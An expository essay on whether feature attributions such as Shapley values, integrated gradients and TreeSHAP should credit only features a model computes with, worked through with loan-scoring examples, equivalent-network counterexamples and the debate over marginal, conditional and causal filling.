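# Should feature attributions credit only the features a model uses?

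## What a feature attribution is and how features are removed

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. It gives each input a number, which is the amount that input moved the prediction up or down. Feature attributions became popular because the most widely used models, tree ensembles and neural networks, have too many parameters for people to work out what each input does by inspection. Different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey traces much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

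A bank's model scores loan applicants on income and existing debt and ignores body weight. The bank refuses a heavy applicant. In one sense, her weight clearly can't be part of the explanation, because changing it alone would not change her score. But her weight could still be a clue to her score if heavier people in the bank's records tend to have lower incomes, and it could be one of the causes of her score if employers have paid her less because of it. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution should reflect facts of this kind. Much of their disagreement is about how the calculation should treat missing inputs.

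A model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, called features, and returns a single number $f(x)$, the prediction. An attribution assigns an amount $\phi_i$ to each feature. In the additive methods discussed here, these amounts sum to the difference between $f(x)$ and a reference prediction, such as the average prediction for all loan applicants. For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, the obvious choice for $\phi_i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that even this simple formula measures a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, which a loan applicant's age never takes.

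### The Shapley value

Most of the debate concerns attributions that use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Think of a company whose profit on a given day, $v(S)$, depends on the set $S$ of employees who come to work. To find one employee's share, let the employees arrive one at a time in random order, note how much the profit rises when that employee walks in, and average over all orders. As a formula, with $N$ the set of all $n$ players:

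$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before player $i$.

In the loan model, the players are two features, income and debt, each either low or high. The model returns 80 points for high income and low debt, 60 for high income and high debt, 50 for low income and low debt, and 10 for low income and high debt. The refused applicant has low income and high debt, so she scores 10. The reference applicant has high income and low debt, and scores 80. A missing feature takes the reference applicant's value, so $v$ is 80 when neither of the refused applicant's features is known, 50 when only her income is known, 60 when only her debt is known, and 10 when both are known.

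If income comes first, it lowers the score from 80 to 50, a change of −30, and debt then accounts for −40. If debt comes first, it accounts for −20 and income for −50. Averaging the two orders gives −40 for income and −30 for debt, which add up to the 70-point gap between the applicant and the reference. The order matters because low income and high debt together lower the score by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits those 20 points evenly.

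The rule owes its standing to a uniqueness theorem. It is the only way of dividing the payoff that meets four conditions, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, list for the case of model explanation:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the whole difference between knowing every feature and knowing none.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
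- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.

All four axioms are conditions on $v$, and the theorem doesn't specify how to choose $v$. Any choice yields shares that satisfy the axioms for that $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the theorem therefore doesn't single out one attribution method, because researchers have built many different games from the same model and each game has its own unique answer. A feature that $f$ ignores can still add something to $v$, in which case the null-player condition doesn't apply to it. The dummy axiom, which requires that such a feature get zero anyway, is an addition to Shapley's axioms.

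### What stands in for a missing feature

The loan function $f$ needs two numbers, so it can't be evaluated on income alone, whereas a company can still operate when an employee is absent. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and each has a convention for handling the missing inputs. These methods need a value function, a rule $v(S)$ for what counts as the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The paper places two natural requirements on this rule. Its result should depend only on the known features, and it should equal the model's actual output $f(x)$ when all features are known, but many different rules meet both requirements.

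Three conventions, or fillings, are basic. Write $x_S$ for the applicant's known values and $\bar S$ for the missing features. The simplest filling is a fixed baseline, a single reference input $r$ that supplies whatever is missing:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

The result is the baseline Shapley value, the kind computed above. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of $r$. Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 survey, describe a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and an all-zeros baseline. With men coded as 0, being male gets an attribution of zero. If men are instead coded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same, being male gets −10. A baseline of averages fixes this problem for linear models, but it compares everyone with a person who is half male and half female.

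Averaging over many people avoids the dependence on one reference input. Marginal filling draws the missing features from their distribution in the population without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad X_{\bar S} \sim p(x_{\bar S})$$

If several features are missing they come from their joint distribution, so the links among them survive. Only the link between the missing features and the known ones disappears. Conditional filling keeps that link as well. It draws the missing features from their distribution among people who share the applicant's known values:

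$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose that of every ten applicants in the bank's records, four have low income and high debt, four have high income and low debt, one is low on both and one is high on both. The average score is 47. If we know only that the refused applicant has low income, marginal filling gives the mean of 10 and 50, which is 30, because half of all applicants have high debt. But four in five low-income applicants have high debt, so conditional filling gives 18. The full calculation follows.

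| Filling | Neither known | Income known | Debt known | Both known | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 80 | 50 | 60 | 10 | −40 | −30 |
| Marginal | 47 | 30 | 35 | 10 | −21 | −16 |
| Conditional | 47 | 18 | 20 | 10 | −19.5 | −17.5 |

The baseline shares are larger mainly because the comparison is with an applicant who scores 80 instead of with the average. The marginal and conditional rows divide the same 37-point gap differently. The two shares are closer together under conditional filling because learning either feature also reveals something about the other.

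That difference disappears when the features are independent, meaning that $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\bar S})$ for every set $S$, because both expectations then average the same function over the same distribution. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, half of the low-income applicants would have high debt, the same share as among all applicants, and both fillings would give 30 when income is known. Sarpong and Commey state that the two value functions agree only in this case. When features are dependent, the two may still agree for a particular model, such as a constant function, but there are always models for which they differ.

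*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect in a linear model, $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, whose inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. Marginal Shapley values for a linear model are $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean, so at the point (1, 1, 1) they are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. Conditional Shapley values are the same if the inputs are independent. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$, working through the formula gives $2 + \rho/2$ for $x_2$ and $3 - \rho/2$ for $x_3$, and both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches one.

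*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used software package SHAP, defines its attributions with the conditional expectation. Because the conditional expectation is hard to compute, the paper proposes approximating it with the marginal expectation by assuming that features are independent, as several earlier methods already did. People who think the conditional expectation is the right target see the approximation as a source of error to reduce. Others think the marginal expectation is the correct quantity, so in their view a closer approximation to the conditional expectation makes the attributions worse.

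Conditional filling is much harder to compute than marginal filling. Marginal filling involves taking rows from the bank's records, overwriting the known columns with the applicant's values, running the model on each row and averaging the outputs. This amounts to averaging baseline Shapley values over many baselines. Conditional filling requires knowing how the missing features are distributed for every possible set of known ones, and there are $2^n$ such sets. Looking up matching rows soon fails because, to use the 2022 survey's example, few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall. Sundararajan and Najmi work out the extreme case, in which each of the applicant's values is unique in the data. The only row that matches her on any feature is then her own, so $v(S)$ equals $f(x)$ as soon as one feature is known, and all features receive equal shares whatever the function is. Researchers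 therefore fit a second model to estimate the conditional expectations, so the attributions also depend on that model's quality.

There are many other ways to remove features. Some methods use a uniform distribution over each feature's range, some draw each missing feature independently of all the others, and some retrain the model on each subset of features. Image methods blur the region they want to remove, which Covert and colleagues class as imperfect removal because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels. *InstaSHAP* and similar recent papers treat baseline, marginal and conditional filling as standard, and most of the argument is about the last two.

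### Two meanings of "interventional"

A fourth filling draws on causal knowledge. Judea Pearl's notation $do(X = x)$ marks the difference between setting a variable to a value and merely observing that it has the value. A barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not bring one on. The corresponding value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

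and its meaning depends on what one imagines setting. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply it to the numbers that go into the program. They distinguish the applicant's true income from the figure in the income field. Overwriting that figure is an input intervention: the person stays as she is, her debt included. The missing features keep their ordinary distribution, and the formula reduces to marginal filling.

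Heskes and colleagues apply the same formula to the person. Changing what she actually earns is a world intervention, which also affects whatever her earnings influence. Suppose that low income drives people into debt, that debt has no effect on income, and that nothing else links the two. Setting income to low then changes how much debt to expect, as in the conditional row of the table, and $v$ is 18. Setting debt to high does not change income, as in the marginal row, and $v$ is 35. The shares are −27 for income and −10 for debt, because income gets credit for the debt it tends to produce. These are called causal Shapley values. Unlike the other kinds, they require a causal account of how the features are related, which is seldom available.

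The word "interventional" could reasonably describe either construction, and authors have used it for both. Chen and colleagues (2020) call marginal Shapley values interventional and conditional ones observational. Sarpong and Commey still label marginal filling "interventional" in 2026. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), Gevaert and Saeys use the word for the causal method of Heskes and colleagues and list marginal filling separately. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses it for the general formula and treats marginal Shapley values as a special case. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses another pair of names, "on-manifold" for conditional and "off-manifold" for marginal, which refer to whether the filled-in inputs look like real data.

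Heskes and his co-authors chose the name "causal" because "interventional" was already in use for explanations of the algorithm alone. The 2022 survey prefers "marginal" for the same reason. These two names make the vocabulary unambiguous. Baseline, marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values differ only in what replaces the missing features. When a paper reports "interventional" values, readers can tell which of these they are only from its formula and its account of what the intervention changes.

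### Three ways to be outside the model

The phrase "outside the model" is ambiguous as well, and the applicant's body weight could fit it in three ways.

Suppose the bank asks for weight on its form and feeds it to the model, but changing the weight while holding the other inputs fixed never changes the output. Weight is then an ignored feature. Such features are common. Sundararajan and Najmi used the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to fit a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and seven of the ten features went unused. Under baseline or marginal filling, an ignored feature never changes $v$, so its attribution is always zero. Under conditional filling, it can get a nonzero attribution, because knowing the applicant's weight changes what one expects her income to be.

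Alternatively, the bank may have weight on file, perhaps from an insurance application, but never give it to the model. Weight is then a measured but unmodelled variable. Conditional Shapley values can still give it an attribution, even though it is not an input to the function, because they need only its statistical relationship to the inputs. The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues includes such a case, with data on 25,535 people from an American health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they added body mass index as a fifth player without changing the model, its conditional Shapley values were not zero and the other features became relatively less important.

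There is little difference between an input that a model ignores and a variable that was measured but never given to the model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, ask whether a feature that never affects the output should count as an input, since deleting it from the function would leave the predictions identical. One could also add any recorded variable to the function as an input that it ignores. Anyone computing conditional Shapley values therefore has to choose which variables to count as players, and the model's outputs don't determine that choice.

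Finally, the applicant's weight may have affected her earnings even though nobody ever weighed her. No method can directly estimate a share for an unmeasured cause, because it has no column in the data, but the cause can still change the shares of other features. Heskes and his co-authors give the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, which tend to occur together. If an unrecorded genetic predisposition produces both, making a person obese would not give them apnoea, so causal filling leaves apnoea unchanged when it sets obesity. If each condition worsens the other, setting one changes the other. The model and the data on the two conditions alone can look the same in both cases, but the causal Shapley values differ.

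### Four positions

On the function-only view, an attribution should depend on the function the model computes and not on any variable the function ignores. Defenders of this view connect it with implementation invariance, the requirement that two models with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions. The information view credits a variable for what its value reveals about the model's output, whether or not the model uses it. Defenders of the causal view want credit to follow causes in the world, so a variable that caused the applicant's low income can get some of the credit for her score. Others hold that the choice depends on the explanation's purpose, and that an applicant who wants to know what to change may need different attributions from a scientist who wants to learn about the world that produced the data.

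## The argument that only the computed function should matter

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) make the best-known argument for the function-only view in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, where they argue for implementation invariance. This principle requires that functionally equivalent neural networks, meaning those with equal outputs on all inputs, always get identical attributions, however different their internal structure.

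Their main reason is that attributing a prediction means assigning blame or credit for an output to the input features, a definition that involves only the inputs and the output. If the bank replaced its scoring program with a faster one that gave every possible applicant the same score as the old one, then on this reasoning the refused applicant's low income would be exactly as much to blame for her score as before.

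"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also gives a practical reason. Neural networks often have more adjustable parameters than they need to represent a function, so different parameter settings can produce the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the network's outputs. Training can end at any of these settings, depending on the random values it started from. If a method violates implementation invariance, two people who train the same model on the same data may get different explanations of the same function only because their training started from different random values.

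Implementation invariance only rules out attributions that depend on a model's internals. An attribution may still depend on the input, the reference input and the data used to fill in missing features.

### Why gradients pass the test and DeepLIFT and LRP fail it

The gradient of a model lists, for each feature, how fast the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay put. This rate is a property of the function, so equivalent networks have equal gradients wherever the gradients exist. Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network layer by layer, and one might expect the layers to leave some trace in the result. The chain rule of calculus guarantees that they don't. If $x$ determines an intermediate quantity $h$, and $h$ determines $f$, then

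$$\frac{df}{dx} = \frac{df}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{dx}$$

and the product is the same whatever $h$ the designer chose.

Gradients are nevertheless poor attributions, as a network with one input shows. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the change. Sundararajan and his co-authors rule out such attributions with an axiom called Sensitivity(a), which requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.

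DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid this problem. They also work backwards through the network, but they replace the slope at a point with something closer to the average slope between the baseline and the input. In the one-input example, the average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the 2-unit change in $x$ gives the feature its full credit of 1.

The chain rule does not hold in general for average slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues give a misleading formula to show this. It describes a single chain of quantities, where the intermediate differences cancel and the rule holds. The rule can fail when several inputs feed the same neuron, because the neuron's average slope then reflects the combined change in all of them, and the method applies that one slope to each.

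The paper's own counterexample has two inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$
$$g(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks compute the same function and differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the inner ReLU. When $x_1$ is at least 1, the input to the outer ReLU is $x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ in both networks. When $x_1$ is below 1, that input is never positive, so both networks return 0.

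The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). In $f$, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, twice as much as the output, so DeepLIFT's basic rule applies a slope of 1/2 to everything that feeds that ReLU. $x_1$, which rises by 3, gets an attribution of 1.5, and $x_2$, which rises by 1 and enters with a minus sign, gets −0.5. In $g$, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the slope there is 1. Only $x_1$ passes through the inner ReLU, which turns its rise of 3 into a rise of 2, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets −1. Both pairs add up to 1, but the split depends on where the designer placed the subtraction. LRP also gives the two networks different attributions, according to the paper.

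One possible defence of DeepLIFT is that it is a fast approximation to a better method, Shapley values. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) show in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* that DeepLIFT returns exact Shapley values for a linear model with a baseline of zeros. In the two-network example, the baseline Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, because $x_1$ raises the output by 2 if it changes first and by 1 if it changes second. DeepLIFT returns these values for $f$ but is off by 0.5 on each feature for $g$. Anyone who defends DeepLIFT this way accepts that the right answer depends only on the function and that the network's layout is a source of error.

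A method may also use a network's internals to estimate a quantity that doesn't depend on them. Ancona and his co-authors, for example, estimate Shapley values by passing means and variances through the layers, because computing the values exactly soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. The Shapley values themselves are the same for every equivalent network.

### Integrated gradients and the theorem on path methods

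Sundararajan and his co-authors wanted a method that, like the gradient, ignores implementation and that, like DeepLIFT, isn't fooled by flat regions. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

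The model receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the actual input at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The paper calls this property completeness, and it corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral to within 5%.

For the two equivalent networks, the line runs through the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Both networks return 0 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/2. After that, the output rises at rate 1 in $x_1$ and falls at rate 1 in $x_2$. The gradients are therefore nonzero on only half of the line, so $x_1$ gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and $x_2$ gets −0.5 in both networks.

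A straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. Applying the same recipe to any other path gives another attribution method, and together these are called path methods. The 2017 paper states that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness, a theorem it takes from the economist Eric Friedman's work on sharing costs. If true, this would strongly support the function-only view, because anyone who accepted these four modest conditions would have to use a path method.

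The theorem is false as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the error to a difference between sharing costs and explaining models. Friedman considered costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. Model outputs can fall as well as rise, so attributions must be able to take either sign. Friedman's result also covers only monotone paths, along which each feature moves in only one direction from baseline to input. Without the restriction to nonnegative shares, methods that use non-monotone paths also satisfy the four axioms.

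Such paths can give absurd results. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Take a path that first goes once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). On this path, $x_2$ rises twice while $x_1$ is 1, so $x_2$ gets 2, and $x_1$ falls once while $x_2$ is 1, so $x_1$ gets −1. The attributions add up to the correct total of 1, but $x_1$ gets a negative share even though raising it never lowers the output on the unit square.

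Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, to exclude these cases. It requires that no feature gets a negative attribution if the function never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For smooth functions and a fixed baseline, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. They extend the result to networks with ReLUs, with conditions to handle the points where gradients don't exist.

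The averages matter because they include baseline Shapley values. Each ordering of the $n$ features corresponds to a path that changes one feature at a time, and the Shapley value averages over all $n!$ such paths. The result can differ sharply from integrated gradients. For $f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1,x_2)$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

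They argued for the straight line by claiming that it is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike, but this claim also needed repair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report published counterexamples to it. They single out integrated gradients among monotone path methods by also requiring that changing a feature's units or zero point not change its attribution. The repaired theorems narrow the choice considerably, but much of that narrowing comes from the added axioms.

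### Two decision trees that compute the same function

Attribution methods for decision trees can also violate implementation invariance. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in the SHAP package for models made of decision trees, has two variants. One estimates marginal Shapley values from a sample of background data. The other, called path-dependent, instead uses the number of training examples that went down each branch, which is stored in each tree. To find $v(S)$, it starts at the top of the tree. Where the tree splits on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the person's value. Where the tree splits on a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the number of training examples that took that branch.

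Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, built two trees that compute the same function but for which this procedure gives conflicting answers. Both trees take two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. They return 2.03 when $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2$ is positive, they return 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if $x_1$ is positive. The first tree splits on $x_2$ and then, only if $x_2$ is positive, on $x_1$. The second tree splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$ in both branches. In the training data, 33% of examples have both features negative, 27% have only $x_1$ negative, 1% have only $x_2$ negative and 39% have both positive.

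Consider a person with negative $x_1$ and positive $x_2$. The prediction is 1, which is 0.74 below the average of 1.74. Suppose that only $x_1$ is known. The first tree begins with a question about the missing $x_2$, so TreeSHAP averages over all the training data: 34% of examples lead to 2.03 and the other 66% lead to the second question, where negative $x_1$ gives 1. The result is 1.35. In the second tree, TreeSHAP first follows the branch for negative $x_1$. Among the examples on that branch, 55% have negative $x_2$, so the average is 1.57. The remaining calculations follow in the same way, and the formulas in the paper give these values:

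| Method | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, first tree | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, second tree | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The conditional row assumes that only the sign of each feature carries information about the other. In the first tree, $x_1$ accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall, and in the second, $x_2$ accounts for about three-fifths. Filom and his co-authors rank features by signed value instead of size, which changes which feature ranks first in each tree. Under either ranking, the top feature differs between the two trees for the 27% of people with this combination of signs.

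The table also shows where it comes from. In the first tree, path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the marginal value when $x_1$ is known and the conditional value when $x_2$ is known. In the second tree it does the reverse. The order of the splits determines which convention applies to each feature. More training data wouldn't help, because the procedure converges to neither the marginal nor the conditional Shapley values.

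A training algorithm could produce either tree. Training algorithms usually choose a tree's questions by how well they separate different outcomes. A common measure of the mixing that remains, Gini impurity, is 0.319 after the first tree's opening question and 0.317 after the second's, so a slightly different sample could change which tree is chosen. Filom and colleagues give a similar example for a variant of TreeSHAP that stops at the first missing feature and uses the average at that point. In their example, the two trees contain the same questions in opposite orders and have identical impurities, but the ranking of the features still flips for about a quarter of the data.

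Path-dependent TreeSHAP can even credit a feature that the function ignores. Suppose the bank's tree first splits on whether the applicant is heavy, then has identical splits on income and debt on both branches. Her weight never affects her score. But when only her weight is known, TreeSHAP follows the branch for heavy people and averages the scores of the heavy people in the training data. If they tend to be poorer, her weight gets part of the blame. Removing the redundant split would leave every score unchanged, but her weight would then get no blame.

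### What implementation invariance leaves open

Marginal and conditional Shapley values both satisfy implementation invariance. Each averages $f$ over a distribution of inputs, and replacing the program with an equivalent one changes neither $f$ nor the distribution. Ancona and colleagues point out that every method that works by changing inputs and recording outputs satisfies the requirement. Causal Shapley values satisfy it too, if the causal account of the features stays the same. We therefore can't use implementation invariance to settle the dispute about what should replace a missing feature.

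An example from Janzing and colleagues shows that conditional filling can pass the test of implementation invariance and still credit a feature the model ignores. Two features are each 0 or 1, they always have the same value, and they are 1 half the time. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average. Marginal filling credits all of this to $x_1$. Conditional filling gives each feature 1/4, because knowing either value reveals the other. It passes the test because $x_2$ gets the same 1/4 for every program that returns $x_1$.

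The dummy axiom excludes this result, and it is a separate premise, listed as such by both Sundararajan et al. and Ancona et al. The repaired theorem on path methods also relies on it. Conditional Shapley values fall outside that theorem because they violate the dummy axiom, not because they depend on the implementation.

The argument from the meaning of "blame" doesn't clearly support both requirements. If blame for an output concerns only the output and the input features, correlations among features seem as irrelevant as neurons. But $x_2$ is an input feature, and the phrase "credit for the output" doesn't settle whether an input can earn credit by being informative. Marginal Shapley values also depend on more than the function. If richer people began to apply to the bank, the refused applicant's income would be lower relative to the average and would get more of the blame, although the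 function had stayed the same. A defender of the function-only view needs a reason to let the population affect the size of an attribution while denying any credit to a feature that the function ignores.

Janzing and colleagues add in a footnote that implementation invariance is "pointless" if it refers to functions instead of algorithms. A method defined as a rule that takes a function and returns attributions can't give different answers for two programs that compute the same function, because the rule never receives the programs. The mathematical literature supports their point. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the requirement is implicit in work on cost sharing, which deals with cost functions directly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn drop it from the axioms of the repaired theorem they present, since they define attribution methods as applying to functions.

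The requirement that attributions depend only on the computed function is still useful for judging methods that start from the network or tree itself, and it counts against DeepLIFT, LRP and path-dependent TreeSHAP. It excludes none of the methods that start from the function, because they all meet it.

### The objection that internal computation matters

Some questions about a model seem to concern how it reaches its outputs. One is whether it acts on information that it has worked out from other data. In 2012 the retailer Target drew criticism for predicting from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and sending them advertisements for baby products. A program could do the same without ever receiving a customer's pregnancy status, by inferring it from her purchases and acting on the result. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) calls this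 proxy use and argues, with a supporting theorem, that no satisfactory definition of it can rest on input-output behaviour alone.

The theorem concerns any definition that decides whether a model has proxy use of a protected variable $Z$ by looking only at the function, its input variables and the population. It lists four conditions that such a definition should meet:

- Explicit use: if $Z$ is an input and changing it alone can change the output, the model has proxy use of $Z$.
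- Preprocessing: if a model has proxy use of $Z$, it still has it when a programmer replaces one input with a calculation that always reproduces that input from the others.
- Dummy: adding or removing an ignored input makes no difference.
- Independence: if the inputs are statistically independent of $Z$, the model does not have proxy use of $Z$.

No definition of proxy use meets all four conditions. To prove this, let $X$ and $Z$ be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Take a model that receives $Y$ and $Z$ and returns 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Changing $Z$ changes the output, so by the explicit use condition the model has proxy use of $Z$. By the dummy condition, this remains true if we add $X$ as an ignored input. By the preprocessing condition, it also remains true if we then replace $Y$ with its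 calculation from $X$ and $Z$. But the two appearances of $Z$ now cancel, and the model returns $X$. $Z$ has become an ignored input, so it can be removed under the dummy condition. The remaining model depends only on $X$ but still has proxy use of $Z$, which contradicts the independence condition.

The proof is sound, and its only unusual assumption is a calculation that reproduces $Y$ without error. But a definition can escape the contradiction by giving up any of the four conditions. The preprocessing condition conflicts most with the function-only view, because it requires the verdict to stay the same after a rewriting that can remove $Z$'s influence altogether. Shapley values violate this condition. In the original model, when the output is 1 and the average is 1/2, $Y$ and $Z$ get 1/4 each. After the rewriting, $X$ gets 1/2 and $Z$ gets nothing. A defender of implementation invariance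 can accept this result, since changing $Z$ would not alter any output in the rewritten model.

Datta and colleagues keep versions of all four conditions and apply them to the program's text. On their definition, a program has proxy use of $Z$ if some part of it computes a value equivalent to $Z$ and changing that value could change the output. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses the same approach for race. Under this definition, one program can have proxy use while another with identical outputs does not. For example, a program that combines $X$ with $Z$ and then cancels $Z$ out has proxy use of $Z$, but a program that returns $X$ directly does not. Datta and colleagues accept this as a necessary consequence of their theorem. They also assume that whoever runs the program isn't trying to evade detection.

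One of their examples appears to give more direct support for looking inside the model, but it shows only that checking the outputs for correlations isn't enough. A retailer wants to hide that it uses pregnancy status to target advertisements, so it also sends them to customers who aren't pregnant but rarely look at advertisements, and receiving one is no longer a sign of pregnancy. A second retailer chooses its audience by a mix of products that is, overall, unrelated to pregnancy. Neither retailer's decisions are correlated with pregnancy, but only the first retailer infers it. This doesn't show that the function isn't enough, because the two retailers compute different functions. The first retailer's decisions depend on how often a customer looks at advertisements, and the second's don't.

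Anyone who appeals to the program's text must also decide which parts of it count. A linear model might add $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ first and then add $w_3x_3$. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ together reveal a person's pregnancy status, the program as written never computes the revealing sum, $w_1x_1 + w_3x_3$. Datta and his co-authors let their algorithm rearrange the terms to find that sum. In effect, they ignore some differences between equivalent programs, while implementation invariance ignores all of them. The same question arises for neural networks. A designer can replace one neuron with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, without changing the outputs. This changes a description of the computation that lists neurons, but hardly anyone would want it to change the explanation of a prediction.

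The usual reply to the objection is that attributing an output to inputs and explaining a mechanism are different tasks. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address the logic a network employs. They also describe a case in which attributions led them to examine the mechanism. When they applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This was a fact about the function, but to find its cause they had to inspect the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

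The two equivalent ReLU networks show that the second task is distinct from the first. If the outer ReLU is removed from each, the networks are no longer equivalent. At the input (0, 0), the first then returns −1 and the second returns 0. Someone who plans to modify one of these networks needs to know which one they have, and no attribution that satisfies implementation invariance can distinguish them.

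Lundstrom and colleagues combine the two tasks by dividing each feature's integrated gradient among the neurons of a layer, so that the neurons' shares add up to the original value. They tried this with the image classifier ResNet-152 on a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons in one layer by their contribution to the attribution of the right-hand light and switched off the top 1%. The classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the left-hand light. When they instead switched off the top 1% by contribution to the whole image, confidence fell to 0.939 and the attributions scattered. A single photograph is weak evidence, but it shows that an account of the internals can support predictions about changes to the network that input attributions can't.

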